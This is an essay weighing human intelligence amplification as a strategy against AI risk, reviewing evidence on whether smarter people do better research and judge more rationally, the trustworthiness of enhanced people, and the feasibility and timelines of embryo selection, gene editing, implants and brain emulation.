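In 2006, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the reversal test, a way to check whether people oppose a change only because they prefer things as they are. If someone thinks raising human intelligence would be bad, we can ask whether lowering it would be good. If they think lowering it would also be bad, they are claiming that the present level is about the best possible. That would be a surprising coincidence, and unless they can explain it, we have some reason to suspect status quo bias.

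TsviBT applies the test to the danger from AI. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the danger. He adds that this is "not actually a proof".

The first step is the weakest, because less intelligent people might take longer to build general AI, or never build it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post about growth asked whether a world with dumber politicians would have a better chance at friendly AI. Yudkowsky answered that it would if their stupidity slowed growth or science funding without causing other bad decisions, though he worried that dumber politicians could make things worse in ways he had not imagined. People who accept Wei Dai's upside-down U, and think present AI researchers are on its rising side, would expect less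 intelligent researchers to be safer, so the test would give no reason to suspect these people of status quo bias.

TsviBT's second essay describes another possible answer, that societies have adapted to the intelligence people have now. Schools, laws and social norms work tolerably well with existing people, so a large change in intelligence, up or down, could disrupt them, along with whatever ability they have to control dangerous technology. This would explain why the present level might be better than the levels on either side. But the argument is mainly an objection to rapid change. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, and institutions survived, although psychologists dispute how much of the increase was a real gain in ability.

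The reversal test also can't show how much amplification to aim for. Someone could accept that ten more IQ points would make the world safer and still think that seventy would be too many. Others, persuaded by the upside-down U, could oppose a ten-point gain but welcome one of seventy.

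## Do smarter people do better research and make wiser choices?

Every version of the case for amplification assumes that smarter people would do better research. Most versions also assume that they would use their ability well, by choosing the right problems, noticing their own mistakes and refusing to build something that might kill everyone. There is good evidence for the first assumption, at least among people who already exist, but much weaker evidence for the second.

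### Does extra ability still matter at the top?

The best evidence that extra intelligence affects what people achieve, even among the very able, comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. It counts against the claim, made by many writers, that extra intelligence makes no difference above some level, often given as an IQ of 120. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) explains that very able children nearly all score at the top of ordinary school tests, so those tests can't tell them apart. Stanley instead gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American university entrance exam for students four or five years older.

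The study has followed more than 5,000 people. Twenty years after the test, 30% of those who scored at least 500 on the mathematical or verbal part had doctorates, counting law and medical degrees. Among those who scored at least 700, as one child in 10,000 does, 50% had doctorates. The figure for the United States as a whole is 1%.

*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) describes a comparison of more than 2,300 people in the top 1% of ability, which begins at an IQ of about 137 (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2007). The researchers divided them into quarters by their SAT scores at 13 and compared their achievements more than 25 years later. The top quarter had more doctorates, publications, patents and high incomes than the bottom quarter. For example, 13.2% of the top quarter had a patent, compared with 4.8% of the bottom.

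*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* compared 1,586 participants with others whose highest degree was at the same level, and found that those with higher early maths scores were still more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. So the link doesn't seem to be explained only by more able children going further in education. The participants had come through talent searches and might have been unusually ambitious, but a review, *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems*, reports that the findings within the top 1% also hold in random samples of gifted people.

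So extra ability keeps helping well above 120, but not for everyone, and sometimes not by much. About 87% of the top quarter had no patent. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) found that 4.1% of 1,650 people from the top 1% in mathematical ability had earned tenure at a major research university about four decades after the test. Lubinski and Benbow give figures of 4.3% and 7.5% at research-intensive universities for two groups from the top 1 in 10,000. The proportion therefore less than doubled among people a hundred times as rare, although they had had about ten years less to earn tenure.

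### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, studied 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Contestants are under 20 and can score up to 42 points on six problems. After controlling for country and year, they found that each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.3% more citations. A score one standard deviation (11 points) higher therefore corresponds to about a third more publications and nearly 60% more citations.

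The difference was larger for exceptional achievements. An Olympiad gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten mathematics department. But only about nine contestants (roughly 0.2%) won one, so a few more or fewer winners would change that multiple a lot.

Circumstances mattered too. Contestants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications than contestants from rich countries with the same score, about the drop associated with scoring 13 points lower. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that the whole group would have produced 10% more publications if contestants from poorer countries had published at the rich-country rate. The world could therefore get more from its very able people without amplifying anyone's intelligence, but this would not produce anyone more able than the ablest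 people alive.

### What these studies leave open

If scores follow a normal curve, the top 1 in 10,000 begins at an IQ of about 156. TsviBT hopes for many people around 205. That 49-point gap is larger than the gap between an average person and someone at 145. The benefit of extra ability might keep growing over that range or level off, and we can't find out which by studying existing people.

A correlation also doesn't show what would happen if someone deliberately raised a person's ability. Children with high scores may have had more ambition or better teachers. A high Olympiad score may itself build confidence or help a student get into a better university, and Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge in their online appendix that they cannot directly test for such effects. Lubinski and Benbow stress that exceptional scientific expertise takes much more than exceptional ability, including strong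 interest in the subject and extraordinary commitment to the work. An embryo chosen for gene variants associated with high test scores might grow into an adult who scores well but has no particular wish to do research.

The studies also measure success by publications, citations and patents. These are reasonable measures in mathematics because other mathematicians can check a proof. In alignment, researchers might cite a paper for years without knowing whether its method would work on a superintelligence. Agarwal and Gaule point out that Olympiad problems differ even from ordinary mathematical research, because contestants know that each problem has a solution and have only a few hours to find it. Researchers working on friendly AI don't know in advance whether a particular approach will lead to a solution.

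TsviBT suggests in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that alignment research depends more than capabilities research does on traits less closely related to IQ. These include patience, humility about one's own ideas, the habit of looking for ways a system could fail, and the ability to stay sensible when no experiment will correct a mistake. He gives no measurements, but if he is right, the studies of mathematicians and inventors probably overestimate how much a higher IQ would help alignment. Those studies support the relative speed-up claim to the extent that alignment resembles mathematics. They support the reliability claim much less, because they measure what people produced, not how often they were wrong when they felt sure.

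### Is the shortage one of intelligence or of rationality?

Muehlhauser worried more about a shortage of rationality and philosophical skill than of IQ, and he was not confident that either skill rises predictably with IQ above about 140. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth covers almost exactly that range, but it measured achievement rather than either skill. Above 140, a higher IQ could make people better at proving theorems without making them any better at deciding what to believe.

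One of his reasons was that he knew too many people with high IQs who thought it would be a success to build an AI that maximised Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. Random noise scores very highly by this measure, so such an AI might fill the universe with something like static.

Muehlhauser doubted that rationality keeps rising with IQ, but he thought one piece of evidence suggested it does. He wrote that atheism, which he treated as a sign of rationality, increases with IQ above 140, and he linked to a study. Commenters found that the study did not support this. It reported only that the most prestigious scientists are more atheistic than other scientists, and it did not include their IQs. Muehlhauser replied that he had other reasons to think prestigious scientists have higher IQs, but that tracking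 down all the sources would have taken hours. The mistake doesn't damage his main argument, because it only removes evidence for a view he already doubted.

His other reason was the work of the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who studies how much a person's intelligence and rationality can differ. Rationality here means forming beliefs that fit the evidence and choosing actions that serve one's goals. In 2008, Stanovich and Richard West published a large set of comparisons, mostly between university students' SAT scores and their answers to standard problems from research on biased thinking. Some biases were weaker in students with higher scores, while others were about equally strong regardless of score.

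| Bias | Weaker in abler students? |
|---|---|
| Judging whether an argument is logical by whether its conclusion is believable | Yes |
| Preferring 8 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10 | Yes |
| Answering differently when the same choice has different wording, for students who see both versions | Yes |
| The same, for students who see only one version | Little or not at all |
| Letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate | Little or not at all |
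| Continuing with a bad plan because of money already spent | Little or not at all |
| Judging evidence more kindly when it favours one's own side | Little or not at all |

Stanovich and West argue that intelligence helps people correct a bias once they notice that something needs correcting. A student who sees both wordings of a choice gets a hint that the answers should match, but a high SAT score makes little difference for students who see only one.

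The last bias in the table, myside bias, matters most for friendly AI, because a researcher has to judge evidence about a design they hope is right. In one experiment, American students read about a car that was eight times as likely as an ordinary family car to kill the people in another vehicle. More than three-quarters thought the United States should ban the car when it was German, but only about half thought Germany should ban it when it was a Ford. Students with high SAT scores showed as much bias as the rest. In a 2013 review with Maggie Toplak, Stanovich and West concluded that myside bias has very little relation to intelligence.

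Later studies found a stronger link between intelligence and rationality than earlier ones had. Stanovich, West and Toplak combined many tasks into a long test of rational thinking, published in 2016. Overall scores on it had a correlation of about 0.7 with cognitive ability, so the two shared roughly half their variation. In 2023, Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues gave different tests to 331 people and found a correlation of 0.54. The earlier studies probably found weak relationships partly because a single question measures any trait badly. People with higher IQs do tend to be more rational overall, but there are many exceptions.

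Another finding, that people who are better with numbers show more political bias when they interpret data, has not held up. It came from a well-known 2013 experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, in which Americans interpreted data about gun control, and it suggested that intelligence might make people better at defending whatever they already believed. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and this kind of bias in a large representative sample of Americans. Greater ability apparently neither increases partisan bias nor eliminates it.

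Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people somewhat smarter than Einstein would notice when they were rationalising. If self-knowledge came with intelligence, we might expect abler people in the ordinary range to be less biased in favour of their own side, but we don't see much of this. However, most people in these experiments were students or ordinary volunteers, and very few would have had IQs above 140. The experiments can't confirm Muehlhauser's figure or rule out a change at levels nobody has reached.

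Training might improve rationality where higher intelligence does not. Muehlhauser wanted to know whether anyone could train people to be more rational than the top 5% of LessWrong users, and the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that ran workshops on reasoning, planned to find out. One of his commenters thought that a pill raising everyone's IQ by 50 points would not make the world more rational, but that people who had taken it would learn more from a course in rationality. Another added that it is really hard to be rational if you're stupid. On this view, amplification and training would each make the other more useful.

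### Would smarter people see the danger sooner?

Wei Dai expected researchers as able as von Neumann to realise when building an AI would be too risky. TsviBT has a similar hope for the leaders of AI companies. He argues that most of them don't want everyone to die, so they would stop if they understood that their work would kill everyone, and that smarter people can work out consequences more easily. For example, someone who has understood exponential growth since childhood can look at the first thousand cases of a pandemic and know immediately how worried to be and when.

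TsviBT accepts that very smart people can deceive themselves, especially when their income depends on it. But he thinks self-deception is harder when a danger feels close and concrete, and that knowledge can make an abstract danger feel concrete. Nobody can see HIV on a needle, but a person who knows how the virus spreads would pull their arm away. He thinks people who understand AI deeply enough might react to an unsafe design the same way.

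He also expects smarter people to put some social pressure on AI developers. A developer can now dismiss critics as clever people who don't understand the technology. That would be harder if many people were plainly smarter than the developer and knew more about AI, and nearly all of them said the work was too dangerous.

Experience so far is not very encouraging. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimated that 11 million people have IQs above 145 and said that almost none of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are trying to do anything about the danger from AI. The commenter concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with strategic competence, meaning the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them. Another participant objected that the estimate applied test norms from rich, healthy countries to the whole world. Replies gave revised estimates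 ranging from 1 million to 7.5 million.

Even by the lowest estimate, a great many very able people are doing something else. But the commenter's conclusion doesn't follow, because hardly anyone of ordinary ability works on the problem either. Suppose 1,000 people work on it and half of them have IQs above 145. If 7.5 million people have IQs that high, one in 15,000 of them works on the problem, compared with one in 16 million of everyone else. Very able people would then be about a thousand times as likely to work on it, even though almost none of them do.

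A bigger problem for TsviBT's hope is that brilliant people who know the subject well disagree with one another. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun thinks such fears are greatly exaggerated. Enhanced people might agree more, but TsviBT gives no evidence that they would.

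People can also see the danger and continue anyway. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but their companies kept building more capable systems. More intelligence would not remove a company's fear that a competitor will build such systems first, unless it helped the companies reach an agreement.

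### Money, status and the choice of career

*HIA and X-risk part 2* gives several reasons to expect enhanced people to join AI companies. Very smart people may tend to like ambitious technical puzzles that they can work on alone with a computer. AI companies have the money to seek them out. Able people are already taking these jobs despite years of public warnings about AI, so children who grow up hearing about the danger and the salaries may do the same. Alignment research and campaigns for regulation mostly benefit the whole world in the distant future, and society rarely pays for that kind of benefit.

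Most enhanced people might do neither kind of work. Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010) found in *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* that interests and lifestyle preferences affect career choice even among gifted people. In the four-decade follow-up, about as many of the mathematically gifted people had become top executives or lawyers at major firms as had earned tenure at a major research university. One member of the top 1 in 10,000 was a professional poker player.

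The balance between capabilities and alignment research depends on how enhanced people's choices compare with those of present researchers. Suppose 50,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on alignment. If 5,100 enhanced researchers joined in the same proportion, 5,000 would go into capabilities and 100 into alignment, and each field would grow by 10%. Alignment would grow faster if more than one in 51 of the newcomers chose it. So amplification could shift the balance towards alignment even if the great majority of enhanced researchers worked for AI companies, although those companies would still gain thousands of extremely able employees.

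TsviBT responds to the worry about careers by saying that society already steers many smart people into capabilities research, and that working out how to change this is a hard problem that needs more brainpower. He speculates that some gifted children turn to AI because schools stifled them or other children bullied them, and says this could be true of 4% of such people or 40%. If there were many more gifted children, they would have friends like themselves and might prefer doing science with other people to building a machine scientist. This is possible, but the people expected to fix the incentives would face the same incentives. His argument works only if enough of them turn down well-paid jobs for long enough to change the system.

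### Could we trust enhanced people?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect modestly enhanced people to keep ordinary human motives. In their *If Anyone Builds It* answer, they add that enhanced researchers would only need to become smart enough to work out how to build a friendly superintelligence, without having to stay sane while growing into superintelligences themselves.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there is a "human alignment problem" in a weak sense. Members of any group may pursue their own interests instead of the group's, and this matters far more if the group is creating a superintelligence. They think it is reasonable to worry that such a group might seize power. They expect the problem to be manageable if the people are visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence increases slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with good incentives.

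Those conditions would be hard to meet if everyone had access to amplification, because nobody could limit it to altruistic people. Under the upside-down U, slow enhancement also adds risk, because researchers would spend longer at the levels where they are most likely to build an unfriendly AI by accident. A single supervised team could avoid this by waiting to build AI until its enhancement was complete, but competing companies would be unlikely to wait.

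One forum writer argued that anyone terrified of machines smarter than people should be just as uncomfortable with people who had IQs above 300 and still had normal animal instincts and a normal desire for status. If we should distrust a machine because we can't fully inspect its mind, we should distrust an enhanced person for the same reason.

Another participant in the same discussion distinguished between good behaviour and good intentions. Present AI systems give good answers, but pessimists think that whatever produces those answers has nothing to do with caring about people and may lead to something terrible in a more capable system. Humans do care about other people at least somewhat, and the participant expected them to keep caring unless someone radically rearranged their brains. This is a good reason to trust a person at IQ 180 more than an unfamiliar machine, but a weaker one at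 IQ 300, where the changes to the brain might have to be radical.

Ordinary human motives are not always reassuring, either, since tyrants have had them too. Most ambitious people do limited harm partly because they need other people's help and can't easily deceive everyone. Much greater intelligence might weaken both restraints.

TsviBT lists more reasons for concern in his second essay. People who use a new and controversial technology on themselves may be unusually reckless or overconfident. If others persecute them for it, they may stop caring what society thinks. People who are used to being the smartest in the room may stop listening to advice. And if the first enhanced people form a close community, they may all make the same mistake about AI, and everyone else may trust them too much to object.

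His most general version of the argument compares humanity to a three-year-old. A child who gained an adult's strength and self-control would do little damage, but a child who gained only the strength would be a disaster. If amplification raises IQ without raising wisdom, it may have a similar effect on a species that already has dangerous technology.

### Does moral enhancement have to keep pace?

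The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made a related argument in "The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement" (2008). It is usually easier to harm people than to help them, and science keeps making it easier for small groups to do enormous harm, for example with engineered diseases. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science and increase the number of people able to misuse it. They saw this as a reason against cognitive enhancement unless it came with extensive moral enhancement, which would make people more altruistic and just. They didn't claim that this reason outweighed all the benefits, but they concluded that any further research on cognitive enhancement had to be accompanied by research on moral enhancement.

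Suppose 10,000 people could each cause a global catastrophe alone, and one person in 100,000 would want to. The expected number of people both able and willing is 0.1. If amplification makes a million people able to do it, the expected number rises to 10. To bring that back to 0.1, moral enhancement would have to make willingness a hundred times rarer, which means reaching the few people who least want to be morally enhanced.

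Unfriendly AI is a slightly different danger because its builders may mean no harm. Making them kinder would help only if it also made them more cautious. A kinder researcher might even hurry more, in the hope of curing cancer sooner.

The philosopher John Harris has objected that a drug that left people unable to choose wrongly would take away a valuable freedom. He also argues that better reasoning is one of the best means of moral improvement. If he is right about reasoning, making people smarter would also improve them morally to some extent. But the research on myside bias suggests that cognitive enhancement might not help much when people are judging their own side.

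One commenter on TsviBT's proposal for funding amplification suggested a compromise in which a charity would offer free cognitive enhancement to people who also agreed to moral enhancement. The commenter admitted that someone would have to decide what counts as moral improvement. Someone would also have to find a method that works. Persson and Savulescu discussed oxytocin, a hormone that seemed to make people more willing to trust strangers with money in a 2005 experiment. But trusting strangers is not the same as being good, and a larger replication in 2020 found no overall effect on trust.

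Embryo selection and gene editing face a more basic difficulty in increasing wisdom. To find the gene variants associated with a trait, researchers have to measure it in very large numbers of people. They can do this for IQ, but as one reader of TsviBT's second essay pointed out, nobody has a comparable test for wisdom.

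## Could amplification arrive before advanced AI?

Yudkowsky considered both amplification and AI at the start of his career. He chose AI mainly because he didn't expect amplification to produce people smarter than anyone alive soon enough. His 2008 chapter makes this point by comparing AI to building a 747 and amplification to enlarging a bird. The brain, like the bird, did not evolve to be modified by people, and even a change in the balance of its chemical signals can trigger schizophrenia.

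His extreme case was scanning a person's brain into a computer and then upgrading the copy. Engineers would need more computing power than the brain has to run the copy, because they would have to simulate its biological details. They would need very detailed pictures of neurons at work to make the scan, and other researchers would have been learning from such pictures for years. To upgrade the copy, they would need to know how the brain's parts produce intelligence. People with all of that could probably have built an AI already.

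Yudkowsky also feared that biology would be slow, that regulators would refuse to approve human experiments, and that even geniuses need years to learn their subject. Mozart, for example, started composing at four but took another 13 years to write outstanding symphonies.

He thought it dangerous to neglect friendly AI while waiting for amplification, though he didn't oppose amplification itself. If AI is far harder than amplification, enhanced people will come first anyway, and early work on friendly AI does no harm. If AI is easier, unfriendly AI may arrive before anyone has prepared. Waiting could help only in "a relatively small region of possibility", presumably where the two are about equally hard.

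Wei Dai replied in 2011 that work on friendly AI could do harm if unfriendly AI and amplification are about equally hard and friendly AI is much harder. Suppose unfriendly AI and amplification are both 50 years away, friendly AI is 100 years away, and people worried about AI can bring one project forward by ten years. Friendly AI would still arrive 40 years after unfriendly AI if they chose to speed it up, whereas choosing amplification would produce enhanced people ten years before unfriendly AI. Wei Dai added that people working on friendly AI may leak useful ideas, provoke competitors or build an unfriendly AI by accident, and that it is hard to campaign for slower AI development while trying to build an AI.

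He also pointed out that friendly AI can't be easier to build than unfriendly AI, but that the difficulty of making people smarter doesn't depend on the difficulty of AI, so amplification might turn out to be much easier.

Yudkowsky now recommends investing in amplification, but he still expects AI to come first. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, answers "No" and compares the effort to building a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car. Such a horse might be possible in principle, but people who had started work on one twenty years before the first mass-market car would not have had it ready in time to compete.

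### How much can parents gain by choosing an embryo?

Embryo selection is the only genetic method that parents can already buy. Doctors fertilise several eggs, and a laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo. It then calculates each embryo's polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of gene variants associated with higher or lower IQ. The parents can choose the embryo with the highest score.

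The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is roughly

gain in IQ points = *e* × *r* × 15/√2

Here *r* is the correlation between the score and IQ, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The √2 appears because genetic variance among siblings is half that in the population. The remaining term, *e*, is how many standard deviations the best embryo lies above the average one. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. It rises slowly because an extra embryo helps only if it scores higher than all the others, and very high scores are rare.

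The first row of this table gives the figures from *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom 2014). The other rows use the same formula with less accurate scores.

| Share of IQ variation the score explains | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (2014 assumption) | 4.2 | 11.5 | 18.8 | 24.3 |
| 20% (recent company claim) | 2.7 | 7.3 | 11.9 | 15.4 |
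| 14% (an independent estimate of the ceiling) | 2.2 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 12.9 |
| 4.9% (an earlier score) | 1.3 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.6 |

Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain, and even ten healthy embryos is more than most couples can expect. A better score helps more, but the gain is proportional to *r*, the square root of the share of variation the score explains, so a score must explain four times as much variation to double the gain.

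Shulman and Bostrom asked what a very good polygenic score could achieve, and later estimates have mostly been lower. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which used the genetics of 2016–2017, put the upper limit at 9 IQ points for choosing the best of ten embryos. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the scores then available. It also found that in large real families, the child with the highest score for height usually wasn't the tallest.

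The geneticist Sasha Gusev is similarly sceptical in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. He assumes that a score based on common variants could explain at most 14% of the variation in IQ within families, so choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 6 IQ points. For comparison, one person's results on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average.

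### The newest results within families

A score can predict IQ among unrelated people partly because it picks up differences in upbringing. Parents with certain variants may raise their children differently, for example. That part of the prediction is useless for choosing between embryos, who would all grow up in the same family, so researchers test scores on siblings.

The highest recent figures come from a company with a commercial score. Its researchers tested the score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The score's correlation with results on a reasoning test lasting a few minutes was 0.41 among people in general and 0.36 within families. Such a short test measures ability imprecisely, so the researchers corrected for its unreliability, which raised the within-family correlation to 0.46. Combining this with a smaller sample of American children gave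 0.45, which implies a gain of about 7 points in underlying ability for the best of ten embryos. The uncorrected British figure of 0.36 implies a gain of just under 6.

Outsiders can't fully check this because the company kept its method secret. One of the journal's three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless it included the details. The editor published it anyway, but noted that nobody could independently verify how well the score predicts IQ. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, a King's College London study by Lin, Procopio and colleagues, found a larger drop within families than the company did.

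The company's claim is closer to Gusev's ceiling than it looks. If the tests behind his 14% were as unreliable as the one in UK Biobank, the same correction would raise the ceiling to about 23%, or 8 points for the best of ten. So the two sides may disagree more about how to describe the gain than about its size.

Parents also care about things other than IQ. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, which compares the companies' products, points out that the benefits depend on how parents choose. If they give equal weight to IQ and an unrelated health score, the IQ gain falls from 7.3 points to 5.2.

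Claims about disease can make the technology look more powerful than it is. *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) found that choosing the embryo with the lowest risk score could greatly reduce the risk of some diseases. But many people with a disease are only just over the threshold for diagnosis. Gusev gives the example of severe obesity, defined as a body mass index above 40. A reduction of about one point could cut cases by 45%, even though someone who went from 41 to 40 would have nearly all the same health problems.

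Live Science (2026) names four companies that offer polygenic selection: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a review from May 2026, says that fertility clinics do not offer it as standard care and that professional societies have warned that it is not ready.

Even on the company's figures, this would be weak amplification. If 100,000 children a year came from best-of-ten selection, and their IQs would otherwise have been distributed like the general population's, about 14 of them would have IQs above 160, instead of 3.

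### Repeated selection, embryo editing and cloning

*Iterated embryo selection* describes a way to get past the limit on what one family's embryos can offer. Researchers would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. Repeating the cycle could fit many generations of selection into a few years. Shulman and Bostrom's 2014 table gives an upper limit of 65 IQ points on the gain from five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos, and 130 for ten rounds.

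The main obstacle is making the eggs and sperm. Katsuhiko Hayashi and colleagues in Japan made mouse eggs from skin cells in 2016, and some of the eggs developed into healthy pups. Human cells have proved harder. In 2025, a team in Oregon moved the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and made 82 eggs that could be fertilised. Only about 9% of these developed for six days, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The team thought clinical use was at least a decade away. The method also needs a donated egg each time, so it is unsuitable for selection on a large scale.

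TsviBT thinks the DNA is easier to get right than the epigenomic state, which is the set of chemical marks that help determine which genes are active. A cell with an excellent genome but the wrong marks would not develop into a healthy child.

He estimates that, once the laboratory methods exist, researchers could raise an embryo's score by ten standard deviations in a few months for very roughly $100,000. With a score that explains at least 12% of the variation in IQ, he expects a gain of about 50 points. The company's within-family figure would give 67 points, and the 4.9% score would give only 33. These gains depend on the variants' effects continuing to add up far beyond the observed range. Nobody has had a score ten standard deviations above average, so some of the variants may stop helping or start causing harm in combination.

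With a gain of 50 points, a child who would otherwise have had an IQ of 100 would have an IQ of 150. Reaching TsviBT's target of about 205 would require a baseline of about 155, so it may take either exceptional parents or more selection than his example assumes.

Gene editing could reach the same result by changing the variants directly. The largest effect of any variant in a 2015 study by Gail Davies and colleagues was about half an IQ point, so a gain of 50 points would need at least a hundred edits. Researchers would also have to know which variants cause the difference, since many merely sit near one that does. The biophysicist He Jiankui edited just one gene in the twins whose birth he announced in 2018, and didn't get the exact changes he aimed for. A Chinese court sent him to prison. In 2025 the American company Preventive announced that it had about $30 million to study whether embryo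 editing could safely prevent disease.

Cloning, which Wei Dai suggested in 2011, would not require anyone to know which genetic variants affect intelligence. The IQs of identical twins raised apart correlate at roughly 0.75, so clones of someone with an IQ of 180 might average about 160. That would be a far larger gain than parents can get by choosing among ordinary embryos, but cloning can't produce anyone with a better genome than the original. Many countries ban human cloning, and the safety problems would be serious.

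### Could adults become smarter?

Treatments for adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. They could also go to people who already understand alignment.

TsviBT uses "Algernon's law" to explain why we shouldn't expect amplification to be easy. If a simple change to the brain made people smarter without drawbacks, it would probably have evolved already. There are some exceptions. For example, brains evolved when energy was scarce, whereas people today can simply eat more. But a pill that adjusts one chemical in the brain makes the kind of change that has had plenty of chances to evolve.

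Existing drugs fit that expectation. In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues combined many trials in healthy adults and found average improvements of about 0.21 standard deviations for methylphenidate (Ritalin) and 0.12 for modafinil. On an IQ scale, those would be about 3 and 2 points, although the trials mostly measured narrower abilities such as memory and attention. In a 2023 experiment by Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues, 40 people had to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a backpack. People who took stimulants or modafinil worked harder but made worse choices. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that if a drug can't make somebody smarter than the smartest living person, it may be more useful to find a very smart person and ask them to work on the problem.

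Adult gene editing might have a larger effect. TsviBT's optimistic ceiling is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. He expects less from it than from editing embryos because many of the relevant genes are no longer active in adults, some periods for learning have passed, and the treatment would miss many cells. Biologists would have to make dozens of edits in a large share of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons without damaging them. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby with an editing therapy designed for him alone. It corrected a single mutation in liver cells, which are much easier to reach than brain cells.

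TsviBT also suggests looking for signalling molecules that could return an adult brain to a childlike state of learning, much as one hormone can set off many changes in the body. He says he has not studied this enough to know whether it makes sense. An adult brain may have permanently lost some of the connections it would need.

### Brain implants and brain emulation

A brain implant could give a person faster access to a computer, but *If Anyone Builds It* points out that reading a screen is already a good way to get information from the internet into a brain. To do much better, an implant would have to place knowledge among a person's existing thoughts and skills in a form the brain could use, and nobody knows how the brain stores those thoughts and skills.

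TsviBT has more hope for implants that connect parts of the brain to each other, because neurons can already use signals from other neurons. He thinks a major effect on problem-solving would take over a million connections, and existing implants have fewer than 10,000. Neuralink's device, first implanted in a person in January 2024, has 1,024 electrodes. About 200 million fibres naturally connect the two halves of the brain. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record.

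Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, going from 10,000 connections to a million would take about 46 years. Heavy investment could speed this up, but surgeons would still have to show that an implant with that many connections was safe in healthy people.

Connecting two people's brains might take a hundred times fewer connections. TsviBT thinks this will probably be feasible soon and is worth trying, although he isn't sure it would help the pair do philosophy much better than talking would.

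Once the technology worked, brain emulation would produce results sooner than the other methods. Engineers could copy an experienced researcher's brain, run the copy faster than a living brain and make more copies. But they are far from being able to do this. In 2024, scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram doesn't show how each neuron changes as it learns. TsviBT says researchers know little about the processes in neurons that take longer than about five seconds, and he thinks these processes are essential for thinking.

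A commenter on TsviBT's overview thought emulation was closer than he suggested, because the prediction market Manifold gave it a 48% chance by 2039. Another replied that such markets are weak evidence about distant events, since people have more incentive to bet on questions that will pay out soon.

Emulation could also make the problem worse. TsviBT warns that a partial success might teach people how to build general AI, and that an imperfect copy of a brain might end up with distorted human values. Engineers could keep adding hardware to such a copy, whereas the skull limits the size of a biological brain.

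### When could enhanced researchers start work?

A child conceived in 2027 would turn 22 around 2050, which is about the earliest that embryo selection could produce a new generation of researchers. Their IQs would be only a few points higher than they would otherwise have been. An exceptional student might start research at 18, but most people need several years of training after their first degree.

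Strong amplification would take longer. One participant in the discussion of TsviBT's second essay guessed that researchers could have a strong genetic method ready in 5 to 10 years with something like $200 million to $1 billion. If the method were ready in 2036, the first children would turn 22 in about 2059. Another participant expected society to be more cautious, with doctors waiting for one lightly modified generation to grow up healthy before making larger changes in the next. By that participant's estimate, which they called a wild guess, gains of even 20 to 30 points would take about 50 years, or until around 2076.

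*If Anyone Builds It* suggests that AI tools might speed up the laboratory work, but they can't make a child grow up faster. An adult treatment finished as late as 2058 could therefore still produce enhanced researchers before a genetic method ready in 2036.

Forecasts for advanced AI vary widely. The AI Futures Project has proposed slowing research to delay superintelligence until 2040, so it evidently expects superintelligence well before then without a slowdown. Even if the proposal succeeded, a child conceived in 2027 would be only 12 when superintelligence arrived.

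*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports later dates. It defines general AI as a system better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of prediction.

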